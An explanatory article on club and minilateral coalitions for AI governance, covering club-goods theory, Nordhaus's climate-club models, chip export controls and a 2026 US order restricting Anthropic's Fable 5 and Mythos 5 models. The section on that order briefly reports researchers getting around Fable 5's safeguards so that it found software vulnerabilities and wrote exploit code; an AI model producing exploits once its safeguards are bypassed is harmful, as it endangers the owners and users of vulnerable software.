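# Club and minilateral approaches to AI cooperation

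## What clubs and minilateral coalitions are

A minilateral coalition is a small group of states that cooperate outside universal bodies such as the United Nations. Some are also clubs, whose members share a benefit and can feasibly exclude non-members from it. Governments have set up several minilateral coalitions on artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2021. These groups deal with the advanced chips used to train AI models, safety testing, military uses of AI and rules for developers. The United States leads most of them. China belongs to none of the American-led groups and launched its own organisation in July 2026. Scholars disagree about whether such coalitions will grow into a wider regime, as the postwar trade system did, or harden into two rival blocs.

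Robert Falkner, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, told E&E News that for many pundits a club is "just any arrangement that is less than multilateral". This loose definition leaves out whether the members have anything they can withhold, which is the most important feature of a club.

### Private, public and club goods

Economists classify goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is more excludable the more fully and cheaply someone can prevent outsiders from using it.

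A private good is rival and excludable. A sandwich is one, because only one person can eat it and the shop can refuse to give it to anyone who doesn't pay. An hour of processing time on an AI chip is another, because nobody else can use the chip while one developer's training run occupies it, and the owner can turn customers away.

A public good is one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for anyone who walks past, and an extra pedestrian does not dim it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, comes close to being a public good. Downloads leave the original intact, and the developer has no practical way to recall copies after release.

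A club good is excludable but not rival, at least until it gets crowded. A members' swimming pool is a familiar example. In AI, an example could be the confidential findings of a joint safety test on a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Ten governments can read the same report as easily as two can, and they can decline to send it to an eleventh. Crowding in this case means a greater risk of a leak as the report circulates more widely, and a leak would end the exclusion.

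Excludability is a matter of degree and partly of choice. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can refuse users, but it loses that power if it publishes the parameters. Governments can also change whether a good is excludable. *A minilateral solution for global climate change* (Falkner, 2015) gives the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as the model case. Its members reserved lower tariffs, market access and a dispute settlement procedure for one another, so a state had to join to enjoy the benefits of freer trade. The agreement began with 23 countries, and by April 2015 its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 161 members.

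A club cannot restrict climate protection to its members, because a cut in emissions anywhere benefits everyone. Falkner therefore argues that a climate club has to offer its members some other benefit that outsiders don't get, such as cheap finance or shared technology, but he doubts that such benefits will move the largest emitters. AI involves both kinds of good. A government can stop a shipment of chips at the border, but a lower risk of a catastrophic AI accident would benefit members and outsiders alike.

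### Three things that people call a club

In the loosest sense, a club is a small forum where officials from a few states try to reach agreement. Members get little that outsiders lack except a seat. The Major Economies Forum, launched in March 2009 to bring 17 large emitters together on climate, was a club in this sense. According to *Climate clubs* (Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl, 2021), it served mostly as a discussion club after that year's Copenhagen climate conference, and its members never agreed on actual emission reductions. In AI, the obvious counterpart is the G7 group of rich democracies.

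Other groups pool a benefit and reserve it for members, as the early GATT did with tariff cuts. Members must follow the rules to get the benefit, and the threat of losing it gives them a reason to keep complying. AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, works partly this way, because its members have relaxed some licence rules on defence technology for one another.

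The most demanding kind of club also penalises outsiders. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with states that stayed out, and Falkner reports a widely held view that these restrictions drew in nearly every country. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar climate club that would impose a tariff on imports from non-members. The closest equivalent in AI is the export controls on advanced chips that the United States and some of its allies apply to China. Export controls are legal rules that require a licence, which the government may refuse, to send goods, software or know-how abroad.

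Falkner and colleagues instead separate "normative" clubs, whose members declare a common aim, from "bargaining" clubs, whose members negotiate targets, and they put exclusive benefits and sanctions together in a single "transformational" type. Combining benefits and sanctions matters little in climate policy, where transformational clubs exist mainly as proposals. For AI, it is useful to separate benefits from penalties because they affect outsiders differently. One test is whether an outsider is worse off than if the group had never formed. A state that misses a pooled benefit is roughly as well off, but a penalised state is worse off and has a new reason to retaliate or build substitutes. The distinction blurs when members withdraw something they used to sell freely, as with the chip controls, which both withhold a benefit and impose a penalty.

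In *Climate club politics*, Unger reviewed 136 publications on climate clubs and found that a majority analysed hypothetical ones. She found that none of the existing clubs applies tariffs and that many resemble technical forums. Falkner and colleagues think this is because most major powers reject comprehensive, binding rules when their interests diverge. Most groups called clubs are therefore likely to do less than the term suggests.

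### Why states turn to small groups

Agreement by consensus gets harder as the number of parties rises. Seven states form 21 pairs, each of which may need its own side deal, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. Any party can also hold out, and the final text tends to drift towards what the least willing party will accept. Falkner lists the advantages of smaller groups: negotiators have fewer national circumstances to accommodate, can trade concessions across issues more precisely, and have less reason to posture when they meet in private.

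The Copenhagen climate conference shows both the appeal and the limit of negotiating in small groups. Two weeks of talks among all parties failed to produce the treaty governments had come for. A handful of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then met informally and settled on a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord. But as Falkner points out, they did so by leaving aside the hardest question, how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. A smaller group makes bargaining easier but doesn't align its members' interests. The early GATT rounds worked largely because each of the main powers stood to gain from freer trade.

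Starting small and adding members later also gives founders more control, with a better chance of keeping the group's original purpose intact. Patrick (2015), in *The New “New Multilateralism”*, describes how the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 with a few like-minded states, to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they endorsed the norms the founders had already set. Patrick sees the same desire for control in Washington's wider preference for such groups, arguing that as power spread to states with different values, the United States had less reason to invest in large formal bodies and more reason to choose forums that suited it.

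Patrick credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the term "minilateralism" in 1992, and the journalist Moisés Naím with making it popular. The adjective is a little older. *Three Cheers for a New Baker Initiative* (Hudgins, 1988) quotes a sentence in which James Baker, then US Treasury Secretary, suggested that Washington might try a "market liberalization club" through "minilateral arrangements" if global trade talks stalled. Hudgins welcomed the idea as a way to press reluctant countries to open their markets.

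Minilateralism, in the definition that Falkner quotes from Kahler, is a "system of governance through great power collaboration". *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) contrasts it with the system that the United States promoted after 1945. American officials opposed bilateral and discriminatory deals, which they believed gave the powerful more leverage over the weak, and wanted institutions that most states could hope to join. Joining the GATT or the International Monetary Fund always required what Kahler calls a ticket of admission, but the founders kept it within reach of poorer or weaker states. Richardson, Strauss and colleagues, writing on trade policy, do not limit minilateralism to great powers. They thought that even quite small countries could start a round of liberalisation in a minilateral setting.

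In *Minilateralism*, Naím (2009) used the term to recommend that governments stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He called this the magic number. For trade he proposed the G20, whose members accounted for 85 percent of the world economy. For climate the number was also about 20, since the top 20 polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gases, and for African poverty it was about a dozen. Any other state willing to follow the founders' rules could join later.

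The right number of members is harder to fix than Naím suggested. Falkner found proposals for climate clubs that ranged from twenty members down to two, because their designers disagreed about which states were relevant. A group that wants to cut emissions quickly needs the biggest emitters, including reluctant ones, but a group that aims to set an ambitious example does better without reluctant members. An AI coalition's choice of members will likewise depend on whether it wants to share a technology, restrict one or agree on how to test it.

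Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions. They think some of the work calls for universal membership, while other parts may be feasible only among countries that share values, have the relevant AI capabilities or can move faster than a large body. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new global bodies, similarly says that the G7, the G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on a good deal. Klein and Patrick also warn that this patchwork lets dissatisfied states seek a friendlier forum or found a competing one, which they consider especially common between rivals such as the United States and China.

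The standard complaint against small groups is that they lack legitimacy, because a few powerful states write rules that others must live with but had no say in. Patrick adds that benefits for a small group may crowd out public goods for everyone, and that informal groups weaken accountability.

### The AI supply chain

What an AI coalition can share or withhold depends on how firms make AI. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips using specialised software. Equipment makers such as ASML of the Netherlands build the machines that print the circuits onto silicon, and fabrication plants, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, use these machines to make the chips. Memory makers, notably SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, supply the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of the finished chips in data centres, which also need large amounts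 of electricity and cooling. These data centres provide compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Developers can keep the models on their own servers, rent them out or publish them for anyone to copy. Several steps in this chain are chokepoints, which so few firms or states control that those few can block the whole chain.

### The main AI coalitions

The groups below differ in how much they offer and in how they treat outsiders. The last column shows whether a state outside the group is worse off than if the group had never formed, which is the test given earlier. The year listed for the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) is when its current technology work began, and the year for AUKUS is when its members announced the pact.

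| Coalition | Year | Leading state | What members share | Do outsiders bear a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS Pillar II | 2021 | United States | Advanced defence technology, including military AI | No new one; they still need the licences that members can often skip |
| Quad technology cooperation | 2021 | United States | Technology principles and joint projects | No |
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council | 2021 | United States and European Union jointly | Talks on standards, AI risk and export controls | No |
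| Allied chip export controls | 2022 | United States | Similar limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Yes, chiefly China |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | Japan | Voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers | No |
| International network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | United States at the launch | Methods for testing advanced models | No |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | United States | Coordination on the AI supply chain | Not directly; separate export controls impose one |
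| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 2026 | China | Cooperation on AI development and governance | No |

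## How a club can make cooperation stable

A coalition lasts only if its members continue to find it worthwhile to belong and follow the rules. Economists have studied the conditions for this since James Buchanan's 1965 paper *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, which considers people who share a facility such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop admitting people once the extra crowding outweighs the saving. Such a club is fairly easy to hold together because it can exclude anyone who stops paying.

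### Four conditions for a successful club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applied the idea to states and gave four conditions for success:

- The members have something to share that resembles a public good, whether a golf course or the protection of a military alliance.
- Each member gains from the arrangement even after paying its dues.
- Members can exclude or penalise non-members at fairly low cost to themselves.
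- Nobody inside wants to leave.

In the trade system, for example, the dues are the low barriers that members keep on their own markets. An AI coalition may have the most trouble meeting the third condition. Its members lose revenue if they refuse to sell chips to outsiders, but if they only hold meetings, they have no benefit to withhold from outsiders.

The conditions are harder to meet when a club's purpose is to help the whole world. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) borrows a distinction from the political scientists Prakash and Potoski. A "Buchanan club" exists mainly to produce something that only its members receive, so outsiders cannot free-ride, or benefit without contributing. A "voluntary club" exists mainly to produce a public good, so it has to offer another reason to join.

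Climate clubs are voluntary clubs in this sense. An AI coalition could be a voluntary club, if its members accepted costly limits on dangerous AI development, or a Buchanan club, if they pooled their chips for their own researchers.

### Why countries do too little on their own

Nordhaus begins with a world that has no club. Each country independently chooses its climate policy once, to maximise its own income after subtracting the cost of cutting emissions and the damage it suffers from climate change. The cost of cutting rises with the square of the cut, so each further reduction costs more than the last. The damage depends on global emissions. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes countries differ only in size.

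Let γ (gamma) be the global social cost of carbon, which is the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the world as a whole. Let θ (theta) be a country's share of world output. Because damage is proportional to size, the country itself suffers only θ × γ from each tonne it emits. It will therefore cut emissions until avoiding the next tonne would cost more than that. A country acting alone sets its carbon price at:

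own carbon price = θ × γ

Suppose that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage worldwide. A country with a fifth of world output suffers $10 of that damage and will spend no more than $10 to avoid emitting the tonne, because it ignores the $40 that falls on other countries.

The efficient price, which all countries would set if they acted as one, is the full γ. To see how far the world falls short, take the average of the national prices, weighted by each country's size. This means multiplying each country's price, θ × γ, by θ again and adding up the results:

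world average price = γ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + …) = γ × H

H is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. If one country produced everything, H would be 1 and the price would be efficient. With ten equal countries, each share is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The ten squares add up to 0.1, so the average price is 10 percent of the efficient one. Nordhaus puts the index at about 12 percent for actual national incomes. A more detailed model with 12 regions gave 11 percent, so the simplifications seem to reduce accuracy only slightly.

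The same reasoning would apply to a country that gives up a profitable but risky AI project. The country bears the whole cost, while the rest of the world gets most of the added safety.

### The small coalition paradox

A treaty should help, because two countries that sign one can each set a carbon price equal to the sum of the prices they would set alone, since each now counts the damage to the other. Both gain, so one might expect other countries to join until the treaty covered the world.

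The treaty stops growing early because each new member raises the price that every member must charge. Leaving therefore saves more money as the treaty grows, and a country that leaves still benefits from the remaining members' cuts.

A calculation with identical countries, using the same assumptions about costs and damage, shows when the treaty breaks down. The units are set so that a country acting alone cuts emissions by 1, which is worth 1 to every country and costs ½. In a treaty of *m* countries, each member counts the benefit to all *m*, so it cuts by *m* at a cost of *m*²/2. Together the members cut by *m*², which leaves each with a net gain of *m*²/2. If one country leaves, the remaining members each cut by only *m* − 1, for a total of (*m* − 1)². The country that left gains (*m* − 1)² from their cuts, plus a net ½ from its own.

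| Countries in the treaty | Net gain to a member that stays | Net gain if it leaves | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Stays |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 | Leaves |
| 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 | Leaves |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | Leaves |

The figures omit cuts by countries that were never in the treaty, which are the same in both columns. Each member of a ten-country treaty would gain 25 times as much as each member of a two-country treaty, but it would gain even more by leaving.

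This agrees with Nordhaus's result that, among identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable, however many countries there are and however severe the climate damage. Ten such countries would form five pairs. The average carbon price would be double the price without treaties but only a fifth of the efficient level.

Coalitions that rely on their members' own interest in the public good tend to be either small or shallow, which Nordhaus calls the small coalition paradox. He credits the economist Scott Barrett with the fullest account of it. Barrett studied "self-enforcing" treaties, which no member has a reason to abandon, and reviewed the treaties that governments have signed. According to Nordhaus, Barrett found very few treaties on global public goods that got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and those few included penalties in areas outside the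 treaty's subject.

### How an outside penalty changes the decision

Countries that deal with one another repeatedly can punish a free-rider by cutting back their own efforts. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty because it uses only choices already available within the climate problem. It works poorly in large groups. If forty countries responded to one defector by emitting more, they would also harm themselves, so the threat is hard to believe.

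An external penalty works through a relationship outside the agreement's subject, such as trade. Nordhaus gives the example of a treaty to protect whales whose parties tax imports from a country that keeps hunting. The tax reduces what that country gains by staying out.

His climate club would impose a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Earlier proposals would have taxed only the carbon emitted in making each import, and he argues that such duties do little to persuade countries to join. For example, burning coal for electricity is a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a foreign duty on that electricity's carbon would barely affect the country.

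In his worked example, all the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, it would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining and gain $7.0 billion by free-riding, so it stays out. With a general 4 percent tariff on non-members, it would gain $35.5 billion a year by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out, so it joins.

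Most of that gain comes from the tariffs the United States could charge the countries still outside the club. Once every country has joined, this gain disappears, and fear of being left out has to replace it as the incentive. Nordhaus calculated that, with a 2 percent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member and lose $10 billion as the only country outside.

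#### The simulations

Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. He called a club stable if no group of regions, of any size, could make all its members better off by joining or leaving together. The program started from a set of members, let randomly chosen groups switch sides if everyone in the group benefited, and continued until no group would switch. All but six combinations produced a stable outcome.

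| Carbon price per tonne | No tariff | Low tariff | Higher tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | No region joins | Most or all join | All join at 2% or more |
| $25 | No region joins | 9 of 15 join at 1% | All join at 2% or more |
| $50 | No region joins | About 3 join at 2%, and membership keeps changing | 13 of 15 join at 6% |
| $100 | No region joins | Few join | About 4 join at 9%, and membership keeps changing; some stay out even at 10% |

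The first column shows a more severe form of the small coalition paradox. Nordhaus also started the program with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no penalty for staying out, and the coalition collapsed every time.

The last row shows that tougher rules need a heavier penalty. A large country that suffers a tenth of global damage would charge itself $2.50 a tonne when the global figure is $25, so the club asks it to add $22.50. When the global figure is $100, the club asks it to add $90. Complying becomes much more expensive, but the tariff hurts no more than before, so most countries prefer to pay the tariff. An AI coalition would face the same trade-off, since a penalty large enough to get states to report safety tests may be far too small to make them halt a valuable project.

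Nordhaus rules out side payments because they give members a reason to betray one another. Suppose that three countries can share a gain of 300 and any two of them can decide how to divide it. If the split starts at 100 each, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then win one of them over with a better offer, and any other division can be overturned in the same way.

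Several of Nordhaus's assumptions favour the club. He supposes that governments have amended trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. He also relies on small tariffs, which usually benefit the country charging them at the expense of the country that pays. He notes that most sanctions also hurt the country imposing them. Refusing to export chips does so too, so a chip coalition has to hold its members to a penalty that costs them money. Nordhaus offered the results as an extended example of free-riding and warned of the danger to the trading system.

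The 2015 model also covers only one period, with the economies and emissions of 2011. Nordhaus later wrote in *Climate Club Futures* that such single-period results had suggested limits on how strong clubs could be and had made deep emissions cuts look difficult. That working paper and the article published as *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021) extended the analysis to many periods. Covering many periods matters because carbon prices are likely to rise over time and because, as he had noted in 2015, countries could afford to approach zero emissions only with better technology.

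### Growing a club from a few founders

Nordhaus fixes the club's rules and then asks who would join, while Hovi and colleagues ask whether a few founders could attract everyone else. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which separate actors follow simple rules and affect one another's choices. Its 141 actors, counting the European Union as one, account for 98 percent of both world output and emissions.

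The only condition of membership is that each member spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on reducing emissions. Some actors are "enthusiastic" and start the club without waiting for others. The rest are "reluctant" and join only if they would benefit. Under the rule in the article's *Technical Appendix*, a reluctant actor joins if the value of the club's exclusive benefit, plus the climate damage it would avoid by cutting its own emissions, exceeds 1 percent of its GDP. It ignores other members' cuts, because it benefits from those whether or not it joins.

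The exclusive benefit is easier trade among members, and it becomes more valuable as the club grows:

benefit to a member, as a percentage of its GDP = *s* × ln(the other members' combined share of world output, in percent)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each addition to the club raises the benefit by less than the previous one did. The scale *s* sets the size of the trade benefit. At a scale of 0.1, a club of the United States and the EU would raise each one's GDP by about 0.3 percent, close to published estimates for a transatlantic trade deal. At 0.25, the paper's most optimistic value, the trade benefit alone covers the 1 percent fee once the other members produce more than 55 percent of world output.

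The actor with the most to gain joins first. Its entry increases the benefit on offer, which may persuade another to join, and the process continues until nobody else wants to. The founders then check whether they are better off than with no club at all, and leave if they are not.

In some runs, members can also make conditional pledges, promising to cut their own emissions further if a newcomer joins. This gives the newcomer a reason to join, even though nonmembers would also benefit from the extra cuts, because the members won't make them otherwise.

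| Scale of the trade benefit | Without conditional pledges | With conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three founding groups survive but recruit nobody | Little change, though China joins a club founded by the US and the EU |
| 0.1 | Every founding group except China alone survives, and China joins the others | All but the club founded by China gain India or the US |
| 0.2 | The EU attracts China, India and Indonesia; the US attracts China and India | Every club grows to cover around 80% of world emissions |
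| 0.25 | Everyone joins, unless the founder is China alone or the 30 most vulnerable countries | Everyone joins in every case |

Neither instrument has much effect without the other, unless the trade benefit is implausibly large. When the pledges worked, they were affordable, costing the founders between 0.1 and 1.2 percent of GDP.

Who founds the club matters as much as the size of the benefit. The United States or the EU can start a successful club alone under some conditions, because access to their markets is valuable. China cannot do so without conditional pledges, but it is the easiest large country to recruit, because it emits so much and is vulnerable enough to climate change that its own cuts spare it considerable damage. The 30 most vulnerable countries have the strongest interest in a club but too little economic weight, so without conditional pledges they recruit only China, even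 with the largest trade benefit.

The growth also depends on open membership, meaning that any state that meets the condition may join. Hovi and colleagues point out that groups such as the G7 and the G20 do not satisfy this requirement. Such a group could not grow in this way, however attractive it made membership.

Some of these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the main runs, universal membership avoids climate damage worth three times what it costs. The *Technical Appendix* reports that when this ratio was halved, no club survived with a scale of 0.1 or less, whether or not members could make pledges. Another test added a political penalty for sharing a club with a military adversary. The general pattern held, but deals among the largest emitters suffered, mainly because China had been in armed disputes with the United States and India. The size of the penalty was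 partly guesswork, and a larger one would do more damage. This result deserves some weight in AI because the United States and China regard each other as the main competitor.

The authors also assume that states honour every pledge and comply fully once they join. They say their results show what clubs could do under relatively favourable conditions.

### What climate clubs have actually done

The record of actual climate clubs is much less encouraging than the simulations. A review of seventeen clubs by Weischer, Morgan and Patel, cited by Hovi and colleagues, found that they were little more than forums for political dialogue. Others concluded the same about the Major Economies Forum.

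Unger collects more recent cases that look similar. One study of 93 climate alliances found that few had set concrete goals, let alone numerical ones. Another found that most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either had no coal power when they joined or had nearly phased it out. About 160 countries signed the Global Methane Pledge to cut methane emissions by 30 percent by 2030, but after four years only a few had written concrete plans. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has grown to 46 members, partly because Germany recruited poorer countries to make it more representative.

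These clubs have done useful work on technical advice and neglected pollutants. But Unger reports that members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which deals with short-lived pollutants such as methane, found it harder to agree on common aims as their number grew.

No government has tried what the theory recommends, so this record does not refute it. Existing clubs offer few exclusive benefits, make no conditional pledges and charge no tariffs, and Nordhaus and Hovi and colleagues would all expect such clubs to achieve little. But the record does count against the theory as a guide to policy, because governments have had a decade to set up the kind of club that Nordhaus described and have preferred voluntary groups. Unger attributes this preference partly to the low risk that voluntary groups will clash with domestic priorities. The same preference is likely to make most AI coalitions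 easy to join and undemanding.

### A worked example for AI

The models reduce to a comparison that each state can make for itself. A state joins an AI club if:

access gained + penalties avoided > compliance cost + outside option

Access might mean advanced chips or the findings of joint safety tests. Penalties are the restrictions members place on outsiders. Compliance includes the sales a state gives up and the rules it must enforce at home. The outside option is the value of what the state can get by not joining, including any offer from a rival coalition but excluding the penalties, which are already counted on the other side of the comparison. Any safety the club provides for the whole world does not affect the comparison, because the state benefits whether or not it joins.

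In this example, which uses invented figures, a club has two founders and three candidates, X, Y and Z. Each existing member adds $3 billion a year to the value of access and $1 billion a year to the penalties that a newcomer avoids.

| Candidate | Existing members | Access + penalties avoided | Compliance cost + outside option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Joins |
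| Y | 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 7 + 4 = 11 | Joins |
| Z | 4 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 9 + 6 = 15 | Joins |

X is the only candidate that would join a club of just the founders. Y will join only if membership is worth at least 11. Membership is worth 8 before X joins and 12 afterward, so Y joins once X has. Z joins only because Y has.

Now suppose a rival coalition offers Y cheap computing power worth 2, on condition that it stays out of the club. Y's outside option rises from 4 to 6, so Y now needs 13 from membership to join. Membership is still worth only 12, so Y declines. The club is left with three members, which makes it worth 12 to Z as well. Z needs 15, so it also stays out, even though the rival has offered it nothing.

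The rival's offer to Y has kept both Y and Z out of the club. If the club improves Y's terms by slightly more than 1, Y joins and Z follows. Both sides therefore have reason to compete hardest for states like Y, whose decisions change what others do. If Y accepted the rival's offer after all three had joined, the club's worth would fall to 12 and Z would leave too, while X would stay.

Real members would differ in value. A state that controls a chokepoint might add several times as much as its neighbour to both the club's benefits and its penalties. The models also largely leave out competition for members. Nordhaus let countries choose only whether to join a single global club, partly because allowing rival clubs among 15 regions would have meant checking about a trillion possible groupings. That simplification is reasonable for climate, where no coalition promotes emissions, but much less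 safe for AI, where the United States and China each lead their own organisations.

### When members want to stay ahead

Members of a climate club want outsiders to join, because every new member cuts emissions and everyone benefits from the cuts. They charge outsiders a tariff only to encourage them to join, and it ends once every country has joined. Even the countries that pay it may be better off than with no club. Nordhaus found that all regions, including those that would stay out, would prefer a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to one without penalties, provided the tariff was not too high. Those that stay out gain more from lower climate damage than they lose in trade.

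Members of an AI club may instead want better models or stronger military systems than a rival has. Admitting the rival would then destroy the benefit, and admitting its close partners might let the technology leak. Because the rival could not earn a place by complying, the penalty would give it no reason to comply, only a reason to build substitutes or make offers to states like Y.

This also affects which states the founders admit. In the worked example, they welcomed X, Y and Z because each one made the club more valuable. A founder that wants to preserve a lead would also count each state's access as a loss, and it might turn Z away even though Z was ready to join.

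Many governments want to be ahead of their rivals in advanced AI and also want it to be safe, but these aims call for different treatment of a rival. A penalty can persuade a rival to accept safety rules only if members would lift it in return, while a penalty meant to hold the rival back has to stay in place whatever the rival does. A club could try to pursue the two aims separately, for example by admitting a rival to joint safety testing while still refusing it the most advanced chips. The club would then need some other way to reward the rival for complying.

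The same conflict arose in climate policy. Between 2021 and 2024, the United States and the EU negotiated an arrangement to tax imports of high-emission steel, which they intended to open to other countries later. According to Unger, the United States wanted to exclude China, while the EU may have hoped the tax would push China to make cleaner steel to keep its access to both markets. The two sides never concluded the arrangement.

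## Which AI benefits can be withheld from outsiders

In the worked example, each existing member added $3 billion a year to the value of joining. A real coalition can offer that kind of incentive only if outsiders cannot get the same benefits elsewhere, or would have to wait a long time for them. The possible benefits are advanced chips, rented computing power, access to closed models, the models' weights, early warning of software flaws, safety-test methods and results, investment, and access to members' markets.

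### Advanced chips

Chips are among the easier benefits to withhold because they have to cross a border, and the US Commerce Department can attach conditions to each export licence. Conditions it published in the Federal Register in January 2026 cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. The buyer must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

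The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, also looks at who owns the buyer. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters they should seek a licence before supplying these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the data centre is in another country.

Smugglers get around the controls by buying through companies in third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

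The case of Megaspeed International shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Singapore company supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and it is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in mid-2025. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) relays a report by Axios that President Trump authorised action against suspected diverters three times in 2026 and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly stalled it. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Enforcing the exclusion therefore risked damaging relations with China, in addition to losing sales.

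Chips already delivered keep working for years, so a new export control affects only future supply. The advantage from withholding chips lasts until the excluded country can make comparable ones.

### Rented computing power

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in someone else's data centre. For years the American government did not treat this as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three opinions to that effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill that would let BIS regulate remote access has passed the House of Representatives but has not become law.

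On 16 November 2026 BIS tried to narrow the gap with a rule that took effect immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach unauthorised users.

A day earlier, the State Department had announced that Singapore and eight other partners in Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, had signed a declaration with the United States. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Singapore is therefore a partner against smuggling that the United States also considers a smuggling risk.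 A coalition whose members have busy ports and large data centres may have to watch them almost as closely as it watches outsiders.

Rented compute is easier to withdraw as a club benefit than chips are. If a state breaks the rules, the provider can close an account immediately, but it cannot take back chips the state has bought. The customer still keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded.

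### Access to closed models: the order of June 2026

In principle, a developer can refuse anyone access to a closed model because the model runs only on the developer's servers. The US government tested this in practice when it ordered the American company Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as versions of the same underlying model, which was released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its models for cyber defence.

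Three days later Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model. Mayer Brown reports that the requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, so allies lost access on the same terms as rivals.

The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Even with more time, excluding people by nationality would have been hard. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build models into internal tools that send requests automatically, so a foreign contractor might use a controlled model without logging in to it.

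The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get without American permission.

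The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require licences worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
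| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US approves a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | A set of American organisations |

The letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. This avoided checking each user's passport, because Washington now approved organisations and let them manage their own people.

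On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to Lutnick's letter as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations even though exporting it no longer required a licence, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. An informal understanding between a government and a company can evidently exclude foreigners as effectively as a formal control.

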